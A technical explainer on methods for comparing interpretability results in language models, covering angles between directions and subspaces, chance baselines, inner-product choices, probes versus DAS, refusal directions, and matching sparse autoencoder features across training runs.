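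For the IOI circuits, the most useful next step would be to look for a shared core. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, a method that repeats circuit discovery with different attribution methods, examples and thresholds, and keeps the edges found in more than half the runs. Applying it to Mahale's accurate circuits, one size at a time, would show whether different settings agree on a core, as different word bands did. If the core alone performed the task about as well as the full circuits, the remaining edges would probably be optional. If there were no such core, and the circuits stayed accurate under one another's ablations, the case for different mechanisms would be much stronger.

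## Angles between directions and subspaces

Overlap scores compare findings made of separate parts. Many interpretability methods return a direction or a subspace in a layer's activations, and two of these can be nearly the same without being identical, so researchers compare them by angle. Like IoU, an angle shows whether two analyses found the same thing inside the model, but not whether what they found has the same function.

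Two methods simpler than DAS also return directions. The difference of means is the average activation on prompts with some property, such as requests the model refuses, minus the average on prompts without it. A linear probe predicts the property from a weighted sum of activations, and its weights form a direction.

### From one angle to several

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

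cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For (3, 1) and (3, −1), it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, an angle of 37°. The sign matters for steering vectors, since adding the opposite vector should have the opposite effect. For DAS directions, only the absolute value matters, because swapping the value along v is the same operation as swapping it along −v.

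Two subspaces need several angles, called principal angles. To find them, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose an orthonormal basis for each subspace (unit vectors at right angles to one another) and write the two bases as the columns of matrices U and V.
2. Multiply them to get UᵀV, whose entries are the cosines between the basis vectors of one subspace and those of the other.
3. Compute the singular values of UᵀV. These are the cosines of the principal angles, starting with the smallest angle.

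The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each new vector must be perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace, and so on. The choice of bases doesn't affect these angles. A wall and a floor share a line and are perpendicular to each other, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

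Two subspaces have as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions. A single direction inside a 10-dimensional subspace therefore gives one angle of 0°, which shows that the subspace contains the direction, not that the two are equal.

Researchers usually reduce the angles to one number, and the choice of number can reverse a ranking. Suppose one pair of planes has angles of 0° and 90°, and another has two angles of 50°:

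| Summary | Formula | 0° and 90° | 50° and 50° | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | largest θ | 90° | 50° | Second |
| Mean cosine | average of cos θ | 0.50 | 0.64 | Second |
| Mean squared cosine | average of cos² θ | 0.50 | 0.41 | First |
| Projection distance | √(sum of sin² θ) | 1.00 | 1.08 | First |
| Grassmann distance | √(sum of θ²), in radians | 1.57 | 1.23 | Second |

The first pair of subspaces shares one direction and is orthogonal in the other, while the second pair shares no direction but is roughly aligned throughout. If the concept needs only one direction, the first pair may share it. Listing all the angles lets readers tell these cases apart.

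### Chance levels and ceilings

In high dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d in d dimensions. For GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, so about 95% of random cosines lie between −0.07 and 0.07.

Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the expected mean squared cosine is k/d, and once 2k exceeds d, they must share at least 2k − d dimensions:

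| Size of each subspace (out of 768) | Expected mean squared cosine | Dimensions they must share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 384 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 232 |

Angles are easy to misread without a baseline from random subspaces. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares SAE features of the changes made by fine-tuning with SAE features of the base model. In a 3,584-dimensional space, the subspaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each set had mean principal angles of 72° to 75°, which the paper classifies as near-orthogonal because they are above 70°. But two random subspaces of that size would average about 77°, so the two sets are slightly more aligned than chance.

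The same paper matches each fine-tuning feature with its most similar base feature, finds a mean cosine of 0.071, and compares this with an expected value of about 0. Zero is the expected value for one random pair, not for the best match among many. If the base set also has 16,384 features, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.067, so the result is close to chance.

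These baselines assume that directions spread evenly over the whole space, but real activations vary mostly along a few directions. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) notes that this makes the standard deviation of cosines larger than 1/√d, and that the reciprocal of their variance gives an effective number of dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, estimated that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They used only 200 prompts, too few to detect 200 or more dimensions, so the true number may be higher. With 60 effective dimensions, the standard deviation of a random cosine would be 0.13 instead of 0.016.

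Random vectors are therefore too weak a control. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 between a persona direction and the refusal direction in two models, while cosines with a random vector stayed below 0.05 in absolute value. A stricter control would shuffle the prompts' labels and recompute the directions, or use directions for unrelated concepts from the same layer.

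*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) shows why matched controls matter. It compares activations when a model refuses because it lacks the knowledge with activations when it refuses because the request is unsafe. At every layer, the matched control prompts were more similar to each other than the two types of refusal were, so a high cosine between the refusals would not have been evidence of a shared refusal mechanism.

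Sampling noise also keeps the cosine between two estimated directions below 1, because researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled the prompts behind its refusal directions and found cosines above 0.9 between the resulting estimates, except in some early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between directions from two different methods would be about as high as the cosine between two estimates from the same method.

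### The choice of inner product

An angle is meaningful only between vectors in the same activation space. The activation spaces of separately trained models are arbitrarily oriented, so cosines between vectors from different models mean nothing until a researcher aligns the spaces. Even within one model, a cosine depends on the inner product, the rule for combining two vectors into one number. The usual inner product, u·v, weights every coordinate equally.

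*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training a language model doesn't determine which rule for measuring angles is right. The model calculates the logit for each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that word. Stretching every word vector along one axis and shrinking the activations along it by the same factor leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines.

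"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes a causal inner product, which makes the directions for two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under some assumptions, one such product of two vectors u and v is uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using this product is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

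For example, suppose word vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Two concepts correspond to the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) between word vectors, and the ordinary cosine between these differences is 0.8. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a cosine of 0. The concepts therefore look closely related or unrelated depending on the inner product.

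If the same numbers described changes to an activation, they would have to stretch along the first axis because the word vectors shrink along it. The result would be (9, 1) and (9, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Yao, Li and Liu make the same point about probes and steering vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). Probe weights multiply activations and steering vectors add to them, so a change of coordinates affects the two differently. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore always depends on a choice of inner product, even if that choice is unstated.

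Yao and colleagues also show that the problem depends on the part of the model. An attention head compares queries with keys only through their dot products, so any invertible linear change to the queries can be undone by a matching change to the keys. Angles between query directions are therefore arbitrary, because they can change without affecting the head's attention scores. This particular change does not affect the residual stream.

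Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect of such changes in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Cain applied an invertible map to the last hidden layer and reversed it in the classifier, so the predictions stayed the same. Cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about 1.6 of each activation's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. The experiment shows that such differences can occur, but it doesn't test whether training produces them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, which would explain why plain cosines often work reasonably well.

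Whitening can also affect the results. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that it substantially lowered cosines in all seven embedding models it studied and changed which associations between words were statistically significant. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post criticizing Park and colleagues, found the right angles they predicted practically everywhere, even between concepts that should not have them. In a whitened space with thousands of dimensions, vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular by chance, so right angles are weak evidence that two concepts are independent. A cosine that remains high after whitening is more informative.

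The causal inner product isn't unique. Park and colleagues' conditions leave one free parameter per dimension, and they chose the simplest option without a principle that singles it out. The inner product is also less clearly justified for activations in the middle layers, because it is derived from the word vectors at the end of the model. Reporting the cosine under both the ordinary and the whitened inner product, each with its own baseline, would show whether a conclusion depends on which inner product is used.

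### Different angles, equal effects

Two runs of one method can return different subspaces that work equally well. Suppose the output depends on a single direction e₁, but a researcher uses DAS to find a two-dimensional subspace. One run might return e₁ and e₂ and another e₁ and e₃, where e₂ and e₃ have no effect on later layers. Every swap produces the predicted output in both runs, yet the largest angle between the subspaces is 90° and the mean squared cosine is 0.5. With more spare dimensions, the measured agreement falls further. Two 16-dimensional subspaces with only four dimensions in common would have a mean squared cosine of about 0.25.

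Finding the smallest dimension that works reduces this problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did so for subspaces that represent whether a model's answer is correct. DAS worked best with one to five dimensions in the five models tested, and four of the models did worse with 32. A subspace is sometimes more stable than the directions within it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this for SAE features that don't recur across random seeds.

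Venkatesh and Kurapath give a general argument that steering vectors are non-identifiable. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by about Jv, where J contains the slope of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have about the same effect on the logits. The argument is sound for a single prompt, but J varies between prompts, and a v₀ that satisfies Jv₀ = 0 for all of them may be much harder to find.

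Their experiments are less convincing. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the steered outputs never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Weak steering would also produce such small differences. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, and if either vector strongly affected sentiment, we would expect the other to shift it at least partly the opposite way.

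They also added a perpendicular vector of equal length to each steering vector. For formality in Qwen, this moved the logits almost as far as the steering itself had (40.9 against 43.7), so the added vector clearly affected later layers. As evidence of equivalence, they point out that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random vector. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding the perpendicular one. If only the size of the change mattered, the shift from adding would be 0.71 times the shift from replacing. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence for their claim.

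Small angles can also mislead, because two nearly parallel directions can have different effects on the network. In the two-neuron network of Geiger and colleagues, the direction that carries the first input is only 20° from neuron 1's axis, a cosine of 0.94, but swapping neuron 1 alone did not change the answer. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, but if later layers read only the second coordinate, adding (10, 0) has no effect on them. Mixing an ignored direction with a normally inactive one can even make a patch succeed for the wrong reason, which researchers call the subspace patching illusion.

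### Probes, mean differences and DAS

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared three directions for a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. The directions came from an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (which adds a penalty for large weights), and DAS. To test each direction, they swapped the value along it between the activations for two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the other person's.

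| Direction | Variance of activations along it | Error in predicting the year | Error after the swap | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.02 | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 3.8 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 8.3 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted the year best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Its angle of 84.7° to the causal direction corresponds to a cosine of 0.09, which in 4,096 dimensions is about six standard deviations above the simple chance level. A direction can therefore be significantly aligned with the causal one and still have no effect.

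The explanation lies in how the probes set their weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance with the target, σ² is the variance of the activations, λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of prompts. Least squares sets λ to 0, so it divides by a tiny number wherever the activations barely vary. With the study's 8,000 prompts and a target with a variance of 1, sampling noise alone would typically give a weight of 1.1 to an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, and only 0.004 to one with a standard deviation of 3. With the best ridge penalty, the first weight falls to about 0.0001 and the second hardly changes.

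The formula also relates probes to differences of means. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a binary property point along the difference of means. Ridge probes therefore range from the least-squares probe at λ = 0 to the difference of means at large λ. Two teams that both report a "linear probe" may have used very different values of λ.

Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did for Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out prompts. But in a small transformer trained on sequences with a known structure, the least-squares probe still predicted better than the ridge probe on held-out data, even though its direction was 89.8° from the DAS subspace and had almost no effect on the output.

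Ridge and DAS agree partly because Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best swaps. But they had only about a dozen candidates and fitted each one without using the swaps, so this selection can't explain most of the agreement. The angle between two DAS runs from different random starts would show how much of the remaining 26° is ordinary variation between runs.

Studies of truthfulness and honesty also show that the fitting method matters. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a truth probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% over a wide range of penalties, but the penalty changed which features the probe relied on. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between the logistic-regression probe and the difference of means was 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion, but for honesty it was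 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the 0.80 to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen. When two groups overlap, the probe rotates to separate them better, while the difference of means still connects their centres.

Neither the difference of means nor an unpenalised probe is always better at finding directions that have a causal effect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) steered models along truth directions from several methods, and the difference of means had the weakest effect. For birth year, the unpenalised probe failed instead. A high cosine with either method's direction therefore can't replace an intervention.

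### Eleven directions for refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 types of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or requests that lack necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are distinct.

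The chance level here is unusually high because all but one of the directions are calculated by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages of three unrelated prompt sets are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions that start from the shared harmless average are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Unrelated prompt sets could therefore produce cosines close to the typical ones here, so these cosines are not evidence of a common refusal component. Using a separate harmless pool for each type would remove this effect.

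The choice of method changed the directions less than the type of refusal did. Joad and colleagues rebuilt each direction from the SAE features most associated with its refusal type, and the mean cosines between the rebuilt and original directions ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

Steering along any of the 11 directions gave Gemma similar refusal rates. But at the reported strength it refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, which leaves little room for differences to show. The wording of the refusals did differ. Some directions produced moral objections, and others produced expressions of confusion.

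Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. In Qwen-7B, removing one of them stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of the refusals in a mixed test set, depending on the direction. Removing a direction computed from all 11 types stopped 87.1%. Two directions can therefore look equivalent when added but very different when removed, so a claim that they have the same causal role needs both tests.

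Two directions with a cosine of 0 may still belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction that affects refusal and is perpendicular to the difference of means. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. When they searched for directions where ablating one leaves the others unchanged throughout the network, they found several that still affected refusal.

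## Matching neurons and sparse autoencoder features between runs

Cosine similarity compares two directions that a researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions in no particular order, so anyone comparing two SAEs must first match their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shuffled copy of an SAE. The copy computes the same function, but its feature 17 no longer corresponds to feature 17 of the original. Two training runs that learned identical features, or identical neurons in an MLP block, would also have them in different orders.

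### Rules for pairing features

An SAE feature has an encoder vector that determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder vector that gives the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, their encoder vectors, or both. They can also run both SAEs on the same text and correlate how strongly the features fire on each token. Correlation works for neurons and across different models too, but the result depends on the text. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires only about three times in a sample of 30,000 tokens, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

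The researcher then chooses the pairs. The best-match rule gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if another feature has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each feature once and looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here are the cosines between two tiny dictionaries, A and B:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.91 | 0.82 |
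| A₂ | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Under the best-match rule, A₁ and A₂ both take B₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because 0.82 + 0.87 is more than 0.91 + 0.00.

The usual summary of best matches is the mean maximum cosine:

mean maximum cosine = (1/F) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where F is the number of features in A. It is 0.89 in this example, but 0.86 if we start from B, so some researchers average the two directions. The mean cosine of the Hungarian pairs is 0.84 whichever dictionary comes first.

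In large dictionaries, one-to-one matching and choosing each feature's best match mostly give the same results. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm, which matches features one-to-one, paired the vast majority of them with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues used best matches and found that the resulting set of matched features had an IoU of 0.98 with the set from one-to-one matching.

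The fraction matched is the share of features whose cosine exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. This fraction depends heavily on the exact criterion. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if the encoder matching and the decoder matching, computed separately, give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied a loose and a strict criterion to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with their best match, but only 1.7% met the strict criterion.

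Jedryszek and Crook also take the absolute value of each cosine, so that opposite directions count as a match. This is questionable for most SAEs because their features can't have negative activations. The sign of the cosine therefore matters, as it does for steering vectors.

### Chance levels for best matches

With more candidates, the best match gets closer even if all the candidates are random. In 768 dimensions, the best of 1,024 random directions has an expected cosine of about 0.12 with a given direction, the best of 16,384 about 0.14, and the best of 131,072 about 0.16. (For N random directions in d dimensions, √(2 ln N / d) is an upper bound on this expected cosine. For 16,384 directions, the bound is 0.16.) A larger dictionary therefore scores slightly higher by chance.

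The chance level is much higher when there are few dimensions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested TopK and standard SAEs on artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active features for each input, while standard SAEs use an L1 penalty on total activation. After one-to-one matching, the mean absolute cosine between the learned and true features was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. Two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6, so 0.63 is little evidence that the standard SAEs recovered any true features.

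Two papers build such baselines into their methods. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean matched cosine beside the value for two random dictionaries of the same size. It also correlates the activations of matched features, since two features can point in the same direction but fire in different places. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that with little computing power, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of the random level.

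Random dictionaries are too weak a baseline if the two runs had the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why an earlier study succeeded in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers.

### How many features two runs share

Early results suggested that SAEs were fairly reproducible. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that standard SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with two different seeds learned similar features, as measured by maximum cosine similarity. They also trained SAEs only to preserve the model's final output, not to reconstruct its activations. These learned quite different features with each seed, which suggests that many sets of features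 can produce the same output.

Paulo and Belrose reported much less encouraging results in 2025. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, yet they shared 42% of their features. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of features were shared.

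The cosine similarities of matched features had two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for largely unrelated pairs. The average cosine was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings gave a feature the same partner, and 0.33 when they gave it different ones. The two peaks make a threshold between them less arbitrary, but moving it still reclassifies features that fall in the gap.

Unmatched features often had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy which texts would activate the feature. But the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a different description. An interpretable feature found in one run may thus be missing from another.

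Comparisons with seven more SAEs showed that some features are far more reproducible than others. About 35% of features had no counterpart in any of the eight other SAEs, whereas only about 1% would have had none if every feature had the same 42% chance of a counterpart in each new run.

### Features that always return and features that never do

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this variation feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The count divided by 95 estimates the feature's reappearance probability.

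On average, about 75% of features matched between two SAEs. Comparing a single pair can't show whether the same three-quarters of features always return or every feature returns three-quarters of the time. The results were closer to the first case. About 52% of features were stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Given the overall average, the remaining 38% must have reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average.

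Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, both to how well the SAE reconstructed the activations and to how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. They removed more unstable features to compensate for their firing less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed either measure.

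Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The table compares types at similar levels of explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. (A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.)

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
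| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

TopK is less stable in both comparisons, so its better reconstruction can't fully explain its instability. But in the first comparison, the standard SAE needs nearly three times as many active features to reconstruct about equally well.

### What a low match rate means

Researchers disagree about why so many features fail to recur. Paulo and Belrose doubt that a true list of features exists, and regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activation space. They point out that the share of features that recur falls as the dictionary grows, whereas we might expect it to rise if larger SAEs came closer to a complete list.

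Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features often describe a region of activation space that every run finds but divides differently. For example, in a three-dimensional region, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Each set spans the whole region, so all the principal angles are 0°, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the features match at the usual threshold.

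The effect also appeared in artificial data with 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the first group almost perfectly, but features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less decisive. The unstable features of one SAE lie mostly in a subspace that also captures the unstable features of other SAEs, but these features have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random 480-dimensional subspace would capture about 62% of the squared length of any direction, so only overlap above that level is evidence of a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

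Song and colleagues think that better training can make features much more consistent. They measure consistency with PW-MCC, the mean absolute cosine between features from two runs after one-to-one matching. Their TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. They also cite a theorem that two TopK SAEs must learn the same features, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly and the data contain enough suitable examples. The theorem shows that k · C(F, k)² examples are enough, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of F features. For 16,384 features with 32 active at a time, that is about 10²⁰⁰. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a real language model, and Song and colleagues treat their high score only as empirical evidence.

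Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features that pass a strict test, so the two results don't contradict each other. The SAEs also differed in size and in the activations they reconstructed, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues ranked TopK and a close variant, BatchTopK, highest, while Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Song and colleagues' runs, the standard SAE had many features that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered its average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each type was tuned.

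Training on more data improves feature matching. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have stabilized.

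Even these match rates may be higher than independent runs would produce. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This would almost never happen if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones.

But undertraining can't explain all the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Poor training more plausibly explains the instability of rare features. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the features that fired least often and 0.96 for those that fired most often.

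Spare capacity can also lower the match rate. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with only 80 true features. Each SAE matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 when compared with each other. The extra capacity lets each run learn several acceptable versions of a feature, and different runs learn different versions.

A low match rate could come from any of these causes. Half of GPT-2's SAE features returned in nearly every run, which is hard to reconcile with the view that SAE features are arbitrary. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had far fewer stable features, so stability isn't simply a product of SAE training. But a single run doesn't show which of its features are stable, so a researcher who bases a claim on one feature should check that it recurs in other runs.

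### Making features more reproducible

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised strictly shared features from under 2% to about 35% of the features still alive. A feature counted as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors had not collapsed or become nearly unrelated. With the penalty, adding a feature's direction to the model's activations also changed the output as expected in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

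The penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 when 40 were active per token. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller increase than in the percentage shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of the same size to check.

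Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features with the highest reappearance probabilities to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features. However, the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The further training made some features less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still be useful for reconstruction.

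They also survey other remedies, including tying features to typical data points, making the SAE learn its features in a fixed order, and training on text that the model itself has generated. Constraints like these can make runs agree without making the features more accurate, so high match rates need careful interpretation. For example, an SAE that always returned its starting weights would be perfectly reproducible if every run used the same seed, even though it had learned nothing.

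### Matching by effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li paired features by decoder cosine with the Hungarian algorithm, removed a feature from the activations, separately removed its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

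error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²,

with both sums taken over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A partner that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

| Model and layer | Pairs that pass | Pass rate when both cosines exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
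| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 70% | 89% |

In these settings, no pair passed if its encoder or decoder cosine was 0.7 or less, so high cosines were necessary, but they were not sufficient. None of the 4,608 pairs in which Li shuffled the partners passed either.

The usual threshold is too low for this purpose, as a formula for the error at the edited layer shows:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

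Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Suppose two features have a decoder cosine of 0.7 and fire in the same pattern, so ρ = 1. Even with the most favourable strength, r = 0.7, the error is 0.51, twice the limit. A pair can pass only if c × ρ is at least 0.87.

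This formula doesn't require running the later layers, and it predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so researchers could use it to screen most pairs with less compute. However, one pair had a layer error of only 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, on images that Li had not used to find the pair.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, in case one run had split a feature that another had kept whole. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third setting. So even if two SAEs cover the same region of activation space, an edit to a single feature in one may not transfer to the other. These results come from image models, and pass rates in language models may differ.

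Gerasimov and colleagues mention a recent benchmark that also tests matches by replacing a feature with its partner. If the later layers responded linearly, this replacement would change the output by the difference between the two ablation effects, and both tests would give the same answer.

### Neurons and features in different models

Researchers match neurons between separately trained models by correlating their activations. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of image classifiers, found that some neurons had a single counterpart in another network, while others were shared only as groups that spanned similar subspaces. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. It found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in other models that consistently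 fired on the same inputs. The study subtracted a baseline, each neuron's best correlation with randomly rotated neurons, to account for the advantage of picking the best match from thousands of candidates.

Researchers can't use cosine similarity to match SAE features from different models unless they first align the models' activation spaces. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, reports that the rotation between two transformers trained from different seeds is statistically indistinguishable from a random one.

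Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead matched each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They used models that divide text into the same tokens. They then tested whether the matched features were arranged similarly in the two models, using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA finds linear combinations of the two sets of decoder vectors that correlate strongly, and RSA correlates the distances between features in one SAE with the distances between their matches in the other.

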